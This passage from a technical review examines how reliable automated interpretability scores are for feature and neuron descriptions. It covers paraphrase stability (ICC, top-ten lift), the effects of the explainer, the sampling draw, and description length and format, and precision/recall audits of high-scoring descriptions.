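Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the features' lasting levels, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across its four versions. The ICC would be 1 if every feature kept the same score under rewording, and about 0 if a feature's score with one wording did not help predict its score with another. The estimate can be negative when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features. The team counts 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor.

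Because the ICC is a ratio, it also depends on how much scores differ between features. If paraphrasing moves every score by 0.1, the ICC will be high for a set of features with widely varying scores and low for a set that all score about the same.

Researchers often use scores to pick a few features for closer study, and for them it matters more whether the same features come out on top. The team therefore listed the $k$ highest-scoring features under each of two versions and computed the overlap $J$ between the lists, known as the Jaccard index. It is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They then divided it by the overlap expected from random lists. The result is called the lift:

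$$J = \frac{c}{2k-c}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}.$$

Here $c$ is the number of features on both lists, and $N$ is the number in the whole set. With Pythia's 267 features and lists of ten, the overlap expected by chance is 10/524, or 0.019. Two lists that share seven features contain 13 distinct features, so the overlap is 7/13 and the lift is 28. Identical lists would have a lift of 52.

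### Results for the four scores

| Score | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Top-ten lift, Pythia | Top-ten lift, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.93 | 28 (7 of 10 in common) | 44 (about 9) |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.93 | 43 (9) | 44 (about 9) |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.27 | 9 (3) | 12 (about 4) |
| Purity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 43 (9) | 30 (7 or 8) |

Two random lists of ten would share fewer than one feature on average, so all four scores do better than chance. Simulation and detection have good ICCs on both models, purity on one, and fuzzing on neither.

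The lifts are much less certain than the ICCs because they depend on a few features near the top. For simulation on Pythia, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lift is 9 to 43, which corresponds to three to nine features in common. A top-ten list is also harder to reproduce than a ranking of the whole set because features near the cutoff often have nearly equal scores.

The average simulation score hardly changed. On Apertus, the originals averaged 0.492 and the three sets of paraphrases averaged 0.482, 0.494 and 0.501. On Pythia, the originals averaged 0.670 and the paraphrases 0.649, 0.635 and 0.634. Average detection scores stayed within about 0.01 of one another on each model. Scores for individual features may have changed more than these averages, because a rise for one feature can cancel out a fall for another.

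### From ICC to score points

An ICC of 0.86 doesn't directly tell a researcher how far one feature's score might move. A rough conversion is possible from the published figures. If $s$ is the standard deviation of scores across features in a single version, then the standard deviation of one feature's score across wordings is about

$$s\sqrt{1-\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

For simulation, $s$ is about 0.31 on Pythia and 0.45 on Apertus. The formula gives 0.12 for both models, although their ICCs differ. The confidence intervals for the ICCs are consistent with values from about 0.08 to 0.15. Because the scores of both wordings vary, the standard deviation of the difference between them is $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 0.17. For two features picked at random, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.44 on Pythia and 0.64 on Apertus.

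Suppose a researcher tries two descriptions of one feature, and the second scores 0.1 higher. If the score changes caused by paraphrasing follow a bell curve, the scores of two paraphrases with the same meaning would differ by more than 0.1 for over half of all features. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that the second description is more accurate. The changes are probably less even than a bell curve, with many small ones and a few large ones, but the published figures don't show this.

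Averaging each description's score over four paraphrases would reduce the standard deviation of the difference between two descriptions' scores from 0.17 to about 0.08. Wording affects a comparison of two explainers over 250 features even less, since independent changes of 0.12 in the feature scores leave an error of less than 0.01 in each explainer's average.

However, score changes that go in the same direction for all features don't average out. On Pythia, the original descriptions scored 0.03 higher than the paraphrases on average, while independent changes would produce a gap of only about 0.01. If this were because the paraphrases replaced words that the explainer had borrowed from the example texts, Apertus should show the same gap, but it doesn't.

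By the same conversion, a typical rewording moves the detection score by 0.04 to 0.05. With yes-or-no answers on ten positive and ten negative texts, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, so the rewording changes the scoring model's answer on about one text in 20.

Fuzzing scores move by 0.08 to 0.09, more than detection scores but less than simulation scores, even though simulation has by far the better ICC. Fuzzing's ICC is so low largely because the features' lasting levels hardly differ, with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. Chance is 0.5, and the average fuzzing score was about 0.56 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus.

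Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing responds to surface wording instead of meaning. Their data fit equally well with the possibility that fuzzing barely worked in their set-up and its scores were mostly noise. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation did, so the problem may be specific to this version of the test. Chen also found that stored fuzzing items contain cues to the right answer that are unrelated to the description.

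### Changing the explainer, the texts or the examples

The team ran three companion experiments that changed other parts of the procedure. In one, GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions instead of Gemini Flash, using the same ten texts. In another, the texts came from the Pile, Wikipedia, computer code, and C4, a second collection of web text. In the third, Gemini Flash wrote and scored five new descriptions of each feature, each based on a separate random draw of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.

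The team estimated that rewording accounted for 4 per cent of the instability in simulation scores on Pythia and 5 per cent on Apertus, the draw for 50 and 47 per cent, and the choice of collection for 38 and 39 per cent. These figures come from the paper's detailed table, but the main text puts the draw's share on Pythia at 59 per cent. The shares in the table add up to about 100 per cent without counting lasting differences between features, so they seem to be shares of the instability alone. The team calls them approximate because the experiments varied one choice at a time and overlapped only partly.

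Converted to score points, the contrast looks somewhat different:

| What changed | ICC, Pythia | ICC, Apertus | Movement of one score, Pythia | Movement of one score, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Draw | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

On Pythia, using a new explainer changed a feature's simulation score no more than paraphrasing its description did. This is surprising because a paraphrase should change only the wording, but a new explainer can also change what the description claims. The ICC is lower in the explainer experiment only because scores varied less between features, with a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.31.

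Comparing the paraphrase and explainer experiments requires some caution, because they were not perfectly matched. Both included Gemini Flash's original descriptions of features on the Pile, which should have had about the same average score in each. On Apertus, they averaged 0.49 in the paraphrase experiment and 0.67 in the explainer experiment. The team sampled features separately for each experiment, but with about 250 features in each sample, chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large.

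Changing the text collection lowered the ICC for simulation to 0.03 on Pythia and 0.16 on Apertus. Some of this drop may be legitimate, because a feature that responds to web text may have little to respond to in computer code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which contain similar material, and the team attributes this to chance differences in the texts sampled.

### Feature 2208 and the five draws

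A change in simulation score may have little to do with wording, as Pythia feature 2208 shows. In all five draws, the explainer described the feature as algebraic equations or something very close. The descriptions from draws 0, 1 and 3 are identical as printed ("Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions"), but their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Across all five draws, the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score stayed at 0.65.

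Van der Ben and colleagues use this case to argue that researchers can't check the stability of scores by measuring how similar the descriptions are. They measured similarity with the cosine between text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For feature 2208, the average similarity was 0.96 out of 1. The pattern also holds across all features. On Pythia, descriptions from different draws were more alike (0.89) than those from different explainers (0.85), but their scores agreed far less. Similar descriptions can't guarantee similar scores if the texts change too. Embeddings may also miss a small change that matters, such as replacing "after" with "before".

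The averages for each draw suggest that feature 2208 is less unusual than it looks:

| Draw | Average simulation score, Pythia | Average simulation score, Apertus | Feature 2208 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Feature 2208 scored within 0.1 of the average Pythia feature in every draw except draw 1, where it scored 0.73. Across the five draws, the average scores for Pythia and Apertus have a correlation above 0.99. The two models have different features, and each feature has its own pool of 100 texts, so chance differences between texts should have averaged out. Something about each draw must have shifted the scores of nearly all features in both models.

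The cause is not clear from the figures, but the other metrics help narrow it down. Average purity scores also rose and fell together in the two models, from about 0.6 in draw 1 to about 0.3 in draw 4, while average detection and fuzzing scores stayed almost constant. Simulation and purity use the strength of each activation, whereas detection and fuzzing use only whether the feature fired. The same random seed may have picked texts from the same positions in every feature's ranked list, giving all features an easy selection in one draw and a hard one in another. That would not easily explain the negative average simulation score in draw 4. A poor description should score about zero, so the predictions in that draw tended to run against the true activations.

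The shared shift accounts for only part of the instability. Subtracting each draw's average from its scores would raise the ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor. The shift also can't explain why the top-ten lists from different draws overlapped no more than random ones (lifts of 0.8 and 1.0), because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

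The rest may come from the small number of texts. The team prompted the simulator for one number per text, and if they correlated those numbers over only the ten texts in a draw, scores would vary a great deal by chance. For ten pairs of unrelated numbers, the standard deviation of the correlation is 0.33. Once the shared shift is subtracted, one feature's score moves between draws by about 0.25 on Pythia and 0.28 on Apertus, which chance alone could explain. If it does, the draw experiment shows that ten strongly activating texts are too few for a reliable correlation, but it is weaker evidence about simulation with hundreds of tokens.

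The paraphrase result also may not carry over to token-by-token simulation, because the prompt asks for one number per text. To give that number, a model mostly has to recognize the subject, which any reasonable paraphrase of "algebraic equations" conveys. A model that predicts a number for every token must also decide whether the feature fires on the equals sign, the variable names or the digits, and two paraphrases could easily lead it to different choices. But a score based on more data points is less sensitive to any one prediction. Token-by-token scores could therefore move by more or less than 0.12, and nobody seems to have measured which.

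### One model in every role

Gemini Flash wrote the descriptions, paraphrased them and scored the results. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the scores look more stable than they are, because a model may be especially good at interpreting its own paraphrases. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) had raised a similar concern about using the same model as explainer and simulator. A concept that the model misinterprets can earn a high score, because the simulator repeats the explainer's mistake.

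To test this, the team had GPT-4o-mini write the paraphrases while Gemini Flash kept its other two roles. Their summary table appears to contain a mix-up. The ICCs it lists for Gemini Flash match those reported elsewhere for Pythia, but the lifts match those for Apertus. GPT-4o-mini's lifts fit a sample of Pythia's size, so the fair comparison uses Pythia's figures throughout:

| Score | ICC, Gemini Flash paraphrases | ICC, GPT-4o-mini paraphrases | Top ten in common, Gemini Flash | Top ten in common, GPT-4o-mini |
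|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7 | 5 |
| Detection | 0.82 | 0.87 | 9 | 8 |
| Fuzzing | 0.24 | 0.33 | 3 | 5 |
| Purity | 0.65 | 0.46 | 9 | 7 |

The team concludes that Gemini Flash's paraphrases gave more stable rankings for all four scores. Pythia's figures support this for three scores, but show less stable rankings for fuzzing. The ICCs are higher with Gemini Flash's paraphrases for two scores and lower for the other two, and the confidence intervals overlap for every score. For simulation, an ICC of 0.80 would mean that a paraphrase moves a feature's score by about 0.14 instead of 0.12, if the features vary as much as before. Using the same model to paraphrase and score may therefore have hidden some instability, but probably not much.

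This check changed only the paraphraser. The team used Gemini Flash as the scoring model in every experiment, which they name as a limitation. A stronger check would also change the scoring model, since a simulator that interprets descriptions less well, or differently, might be more sensitive to their wording.

The effect of wording could also be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The team doesn't report scoring the same wording twice, so some of the 0.12 may come from randomness in Gemini Flash's answers. If that randomness caused half of the variance, the effect of wording itself would be about 0.08. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, despite the prompt. The average similarity between versions of a description was about 0.94 on Pythia and 0.95 on Apertus, but a paraphrase that drops a condition could still be that similar.

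### Scores that miss a change in meaning

A score can stay stable under paraphrase because the simulator uses only the general subject of a description and ignores the details. In that case, errors in the details won't change the score either. Testing for this requires descriptions with similar wording but different meanings.

Zhang and Wang ran such a test on 80 synthetic features whose behaviour they had fixed in advance. For each feature, they wrote a correct description and a false one of similar length. Both described the same trigger, but the false one swapped the cases where the feature fires strongly with those where it fires moderately. They then measured how often each scoring method rated the correct description higher, counting ties as half. The best method, DAME, scored 0.42 higher than yes-or-no detection and 0.76 higher than a version of fuzzing. The maximum is 1, so detection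 got at most 0.58 and fuzzing at most 0.24. Guessing would get 0.5, so fuzzing rated the false description higher more often than the correct one.

Detection and fuzzing ignore the strength of activations, so they had little information to use in this test. A method that predicted strength in discrete steps came within 0.12 of the best method. Simulation also predicts strength, so its scores could in principle reflect the swap if the simulator follows the description closely enough.

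Experiments on a related kind of description show both stability and insensitivity. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's entire internal state at one token instead of a single feature. One model turns the state, a long list of numbers, into text, and a second model tries to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the higher the score.

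In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested whether information was hidden in the word choices of the model that wrote the descriptions. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the meaning. Wording mattered more for models the team trained to answer questions about internal states. Simple changes to a question moved evaluation scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

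Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a similar test using a publicly released NLA for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Function words hidden | 0.72 | 85% |
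| Words in random order | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words hidden | 0.04 | 4% |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score slightly more than hiding function words such as "the" and "of". Paraphrasing lowered the score by 11 per cent, which is more than the average drop for simulation in either of van der Ben and colleagues' models. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second model in an NLA learns from the first model's writing style, so any rewording gives it unfamiliar text, whereas Gemini Flash had no special training on feature descriptions.

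Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions with different ones, one at a time. Only about 4 per cent of these changes lowered the score by more than 0.02, whereas paraphrasing a whole description lowered it by 0.09 on average. The 4 per cent is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the score depends on. A paraphrase also alters every sentence rather than a single claim. Even so, a description with one wrong detail would usually have scored higher than a faithful paraphrase of the original.

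## Experiments that change length and format

Most experiments that changed the length or format of descriptions also changed what they claimed, because a model or an algorithm wrote new descriptions. Longer and more structured descriptions sometimes scored higher, but nobody appears to have taken a finished description, added or removed words, and measured the change in simulation score.

### A ten-word limit

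In the experiment that compared two explainers, GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer descriptions than Gemini Flash. Its descriptions also scored slightly higher in simulation, by 0.013 on Pythia and 0.037 on Apertus. To check whether length was distorting the comparison, van der Ben and colleagues repeated it with both explainers limited to ten words.

On Apertus, the limit lowered simulation scores for both explainers. On Pythia it had little effect, and fuzzing scores hardly changed. The paper is inconsistent about detection. Its text says detection scores also fell on Apertus, but the chart caption calls the effect minimal. Both may be loose descriptions of the same small drop. Without the limit, detection scores on Apertus averaged about 0.62, where chance is 0.5, so there was little room for them to drop.

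The paper presents the ten-word averages only as a chart, and the text doesn't say whether the gap between the explainers closed, which the test was meant to find out. It also doesn't explain why the two models differ. Perhaps the limit removed little on Pythia. Many of the descriptions printed from the other experiments already have fewer than ten words, such as "Diseases, infections, and medical conditions", although some look cut off.

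The drop on Apertus suggests that ten words were too few to describe some features, or that the explainers described different patterns when they had less space.

### Five prompts for the same neurons

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) followed OpenAI's procedure for GPT-2 XL neurons but changed how the example texts were presented to the explainer. OpenAI's prompt lists every token with its activation, which takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for a person to follow. The team compared it with four simpler prompts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers and a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Five team members also rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

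| What the explainer sees | Tokens in the prompt | Simulation, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Simulation, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (OpenAI's prompt) | 2,338 | 0.172 | 3.49 | 0.175 | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of the most active tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 4.31 | 0.174 | 4.40 |
| Text with brackets around the most active tokens | 886 | 0.189 | 4.05 | 0.174 | 4.27 |
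| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 4.20 | 0.168 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list, with activations | 1,360 | 0.197 | 3.84 | 0.172 | 4.31 |

The study didn't measure the length or structure of the descriptions, but one printed example shows how they could differ. For a neuron that fires on words about shops, two of the five descriptions were "words related to retail and stores" and "words and phrases related to retail and stores", which mean the same thing. A third had "products" instead of "stores", which changes the meaning. The other two added examples such as "retailers" and "shops".

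With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the evaluations largely agreed. The plain text with a list ranked first and OpenAI's prompt last in both the simulation scores and the human ratings. The team also compared descriptions of 3,880 neurons with those OpenAI had published, which GPT-4 had written and revised. The average similarity was 0.847 with OpenAI's prompt and between 0.872 and 0.880 with the new ones. Layout alone seems to have mattered, since the last prompt in the table contains essentially the same information as OpenAI's in a more readable form and raised both the simulation score and the human rating.

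With GPT-4, the differences between prompts were no larger than chance would produce, and the evaluations now ranked the prompts differently. OpenAI's prompt came first in simulation but last in a test on 19 invented activation patterns whose correct descriptions were known. Current explainers are much stronger than either model, so the GPT-4 results probably better indicate how much the prompt's layout matters now.

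Simulation scores and human ratings also ranked the explainers differently. For neurons that OpenAI had found fairly easy to describe, GPT-3.5's descriptions from OpenAI's prompt scored 0.242 in simulation and GPT-4's scored 0.228. The raters scored GPT-4's much higher, at 4.37 against 3.49. They judged the two explainers' descriptions separately and may have used the scale differently each time, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference of nearly a point. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the simulator, itself a version of GPT-3.5, interpreted GPT-3.5's wording more easily.

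### From one phrase to a weighted sum

Another way to change the format is to replace the phrase with a formula. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, a 2024 study of image models, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron that responds to dogs and other pets, the predicted activation on image $x$ would be

$$s(x) = w_1\,P(\text{dog}\mid x) + w_2\,P(\text{pet}\mid x),$$

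where $P(\text{dog}\mid x)$ is the estimated probability that the image shows a dog, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ say how much each concept contributes.

The team wanted to describe more than a neuron's strongest activations. When they switched off neurons in ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of its total effect on the model's predictions. One neuron fired most strongly on snow and skiing but also, more weakly, on dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top images leave the animals out of their descriptions.

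To build a description, an algorithm first fits weights for thousands of concepts at once, pushing most of the weights towards zero. It then adds concepts to the description one at a time, up to ten, and stops when no new concept raises the correlation on a separate set of images by at least 0.02.

The team scored the results by correlation on all test images, without favouring those that activate the neuron most. SigLIP, the image-and-caption model, estimated the probabilities, and the explainer and simulator used different versions of it. The table compares the weighted sums with CLIP-Dissect, the best of the single-phrase methods they tested.

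| Image model and training images | Single phrase | Weighted sum | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.38 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18, places | 0.22 | 0.44 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

The weighted sums scored at least twice as high for every model, but length can't explain all of this. For the last two models, the sums averaged fewer than two concepts, yet the score still doubled for one and quadrupled for the other. Much of the gain must have come from choosing better concepts, since the algorithm fitted the concepts to the whole range of activations, while CLIP-Dissect relies on the top images.

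A smaller test comes closer to isolating length. For ResNet-50, the team skipped the one-at-a-time search, kept the four or five concepts with the largest weights, and refitted those weights. Going from four concepts to five raised the average score from 0.355 to 0.377, or from 0.296 to 0.314 when the concepts came from human labels. The fifth concept therefore added about 0.02, far less than the 0.19 gained by switching from a single phrase to the full method.

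The choice of simulator also affected the gain. When the team used a model from a different family, the score for weighted sums on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while the score for single phrases fell only from 0.19 to 0.17. The sums still scored higher, but part of their lead had come from using related models to write and score them. A correct description can also lose points because of its vocabulary. The version based on human labels sometimes used rare terms that the team thought a simulator would struggle to interpret, such as "leporid" (a member of the family that includes rabbits).

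The team also used ablation scoring, which puts the predicted activations into the model. A perfect description scores 1, and one that always predicts the average activation scores 0. For ResNet-50, weighted sums scored 0.07 and single phrases 0.02, so even the better format reproduced very little of what the neurons do.

These results may not carry over to written descriptions. The program that evaluates a weighted sum applies the weights exactly, but a language model would have to estimate from "mostly snow, sometimes dogs" how much more often the feature responds to snow than to dogs.

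### Filtering out vague phrases and loose lists

A description can also list several concepts, and a long enough list will fit almost any set of examples. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SAEVerbalizer*, where they trained a language model to describe SAE features. They add the feature's direction, $d_i$ in the SAE equations, to the model's internal activity rather than giving it example texts, and they train its later layers to put that direction into words.

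The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, and many of them were poor. The team checked 200 features from one SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the top texts shared no clear pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate description.

They therefore had a language model filter the descriptions in two stages. For each feature, the model judged what share of the example texts the description matched, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the examples were and how specific the description was. To pass both stages, a description had to match at least 87.5 per cent of the examples in the second stage and score at least 4 on both ratings. Phrases such as "sentence endings" could normally score no more than 2 for specificity.

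The instructions for the second stage allow a comma-separated list if its items describe one shared property. A list of unrelated meanings must get a low specificity rating, even if every example matches one of its items. This rule keeps a description from passing just because it covers every example.

However, the filter uses only texts on which the feature fires. It does not check how often a description also fits texts on which the feature does not fire, so the judge has to guess from the wording whether the description is too broad.

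Meng and colleagues had another language model judge whether each new description agreed with the filtered Neuronpedia description of the same feature, rather than scoring the new descriptions by simulation. Descriptions from the best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed for 52 per cent of features in a broad test set, 56 per cent in a set that had passed a stricter filter, and 80.5 per cent in a third set, taken from the start of the SAE's list. Without the training, the same model's descriptions agreed for between 1 and 3 per cent.

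These figures are a poor measure of specificity, because the judge accepts descriptions that are broader or narrower than the reference. For example, "animals" could count as agreeing with "dogs". The team also tried adding "Answer with a specific label" to the prompt, in both training and testing. Agreement fell by 0.1, 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points on the three sets, which is within chance variation, but specificity could easily have changed without showing up in these figures.

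Some of the printed examples suggest that a short phrase can fit the evidence better than a list. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although its strongest activation is always on the word "forever". The new model's description is simply "forever". However, a short description can still be inaccurate. Another feature peaks on "lively" in texts about debates, music and places, and the new description, "lively atmosphere", doesn't obviously cover the debates. The team selected these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often short descriptions fit well or poorly.

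### The same kind of evidence in different forms

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared formats more directly, but it tested predictions of a model's answers, not a feature's activations. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

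Most of the explanations came from an attribution method, which removes or changes parts of the passage to find which ones influenced the answer. The team put the method's results into several forms. The table shows the average gain in exactly correct predictions across the three models.

| Form of the explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| That sentence, plus its most influential tokens | 8.6 |
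| The most influential tokens alone | −0.3 |
| A fluent rewrite of the evidence by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |

Adding tokens to the sentence lowered the gain by about five points, even though the sentence already contained them. The repeated tokens singled out particular details, which may have led the predictor to give less weight to the rest. Adding more sentences raised the gain, which reached 16.9 points with the top three.

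Hong and Roth conclude from the rewritten version that fluency doesn't make an explanation more useful. This is plausible, but the test doesn't fully separate style from content. GPT-4o-mini had to fit the evidence into one concise sentence, so it may have dropped details that the predictor needed.

The step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering produced the largest gain, 21.5 points on average. Much of this reasoning was useful for the task in general. Reasoning written by Llama 3 raised the predictor's accuracy by 24 points on Llama 3's own answers and by about 18 points on the other two models' answers. An explanation can therefore improve predictions partly by helping the predictor understand the passage, even if it contains nothing specific about the model it is meant to explain. A long feature description might help a simulator in a similar way.

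The ranking of formats may also depend on how the test uses them. In a second test, the team trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, with or without the explanations as extra training data. For the attribution explanations, the gains in the two tests were weakly or negatively related.

### Content, breadth and padding

Extra words can affect a feature description's score in different ways. They may add content, such as the condition "after 'don't'" for the "stop" feature. They may widen the claim by adding alternatives with "or". Or they may only repeat what the description already says.

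*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* comes closest to measuring the value of added content, by comparing descriptions with four and five concepts. The fifth concept isn't padding, because each concept enters the calculation. But it can also broaden the claim, so the gain of 0.02 can't be attributed to content alone. The paper tests on all the images, which makes it unlikely that the score rose only because the description covered more.

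With top-and-random sampling, an added "or" clause could easily raise a description's score even if it lowers the score on the full dataset. The feature in the earlier example fires on 10 of 1,000 items. Suppose a narrow description covers five of those and nothing else, and an explainer adds an "or" clause that covers the other five but also 45 items on which the feature is silent. On all 1,000 items, the score falls from 0.71 to 0.42. On a set of the 10 firing items and 10 random others, it rises from 0.58 to an average of about 0.96, because most sets of 10 random items include none of the 45 mistakes. No study seems to have measured this effect with real "or" lists and a simulator. The closest evidence comes from the tests with extra labels.

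Nobody has isolated the effect of padding in feature descriptions either. Hong and Roth came close with their sentence of repeated tokens, but the repetition also gave the predictor a cue about what to focus on. The paraphrase experiment could provide some evidence, because rewording a description often changes its length slightly, but van der Ben and colleagues don't report whether the longer versions scored higher.

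## Precision and recall of real descriptions

During Bills and colleagues' 2023 study of neurons, team member Leo Gao found a neuron that fires on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". (Earlier sections use "won't" instead of "can't" in this example.) A description that covers every "stop" includes many cases where the neuron doesn't fire, but it still scores well in simulation. Gao was also the first on the team to notice that descriptions were often too broad.

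Later checks found that real descriptions also miss some of the cases where a neuron fires. In the most detailed audit, high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons missed half of the tested firings. No study in this section narrowed a finished description and reported how its simulation score changed. Most compare descriptions that also differ in other ways, or use a different score.

### Test texts that expose the error

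Whether a simulation test reveals that a description is too broad or too narrow depends on the texts used in the test. Suppose a test uses ten 64-token fragments. The neuron fires on one token in each of five fragments, with the same strength each time, and doesn't fire in the other five. The simulator predicts the same nonzero value wherever the description applies and zero elsewhere.

| Five firing fragments | Five silent fragments | Score of "the word 'stop'" | Score of "'stop' after 'don't'" |
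|---|---|---|---|
| All "don't stop" | No "stop" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All "don't stop" | One "bus stop" in each | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Three "don't stop", two "can't stop" | No "stop" | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Three "don't stop", two "can't stop" | One "bus stop" in each | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The accurate description, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", scores 1 on all four sets. Narrowing "the word 'stop'" to "'stop' after 'don't'" can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending only on which set is used.

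Scoring can show that the broad description is too broad only if some fragments where the neuron doesn't fire contain "stop" in other contexts, and random texts rarely do. The narrow description's omission shows up only when "can't stop" appears among the fragments where the neuron fires. If the neuron fires more strongly after "don't", the strongest fragments may all contain "don't", and "can't stop" will appear only among weaker firings.

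### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested some of OpenAI's highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6 per cent, had a description with a simulation score of at least 0.8. The team picked 300 of these neurons at random and built two sets of sentences for each.

The first set measured precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or short phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence containing each one. The team then checked whether the neuron fired on the word or phrase. The second set measured recall. The team searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description.

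The team checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95 per cent were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. The team used a simple program instead of GPT-3.5 for descriptions based on spelling, and removed incorrect and ambiguous sentences.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. This means that, on average, a neuron did not fire in over a third of the cases its description covered, and the description missed half of the neuron's firings in the test. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions contained some information about their neurons. Descriptions based on the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

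These figures may differ from precision and recall in ordinary text. Each of the 20 words counts equally, so a neuron described as "color-related words" is penalized as much for not firing on "magenta" as for not firing on "white", although "white" is far more common. The team also counted any activation above zero as a firing. This makes precision lenient, because even a faint response counts as a success, and recall strict, because OpenAI's explainer based its descriptions on the strongest activations and wasn't shown most of the weak ones.

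The difference between strong and weak firings also helps explain how these descriptions could score at least 0.8. For a rare feature that is either on or off, a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 would give a correlation of about 0.57 on a large corpus. But a neuron's strongest activations affect the correlation most, so a description that predicts them can score well even if it misses many weak firings. The other reason is top-and-random sampling, which favours broad descriptions.

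Across the 300 neurons, simulation scores and F1 had a correlation of −0.1, which is barely distinguishable from zero with a sample of this size. Among these descriptions, which all scored between 0.8 and 1, a higher simulation score did not indicate better precision and recall. A comparison that included neurons scoring 0.2 might have found a clear positive relation, so this result is limited evidence about simulation scores in general.

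Huang and colleagues also tested whether a description fits a group of neurons better than a single one. They took the neurons with the most similar descriptions and trained a simple classifier on their activations. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 of 0.69, so most of the gain came from using more neurons.

The audit did not reword any descriptions, so it does not directly show whether narrowing them would raise or lower their simulation scores. Its examples do show what better wording would have to change.

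### Descriptions that are both too broad and too narrow

The description "days of the week" was too broad for one neuron, which did not fire on days unless they followed the word "on". It was also too narrow, because the neuron fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Changing the description to "days of the week after 'on'" would improve precision but still miss the websites. A better description might be "names after 'on', such as days and websites", which adds the requirement for "on" and includes names other than days.

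The description of a second neuron mentioned only small or minor changes. The team wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about as strongly to words for large changes as to words for small ones. The description therefore seemed too narrow already, and narrowing it further would have made it worse.

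Huang and colleagues read 100 descriptions that missed some of a neuron's firings. In at least six cases, the neuron also fired on the opposite of what was described. One description, for example, was about the word "below", but the neuron also fired on "above". Most of the missed firings had no clear connection to the description, though they often formed a coherent group of their own.

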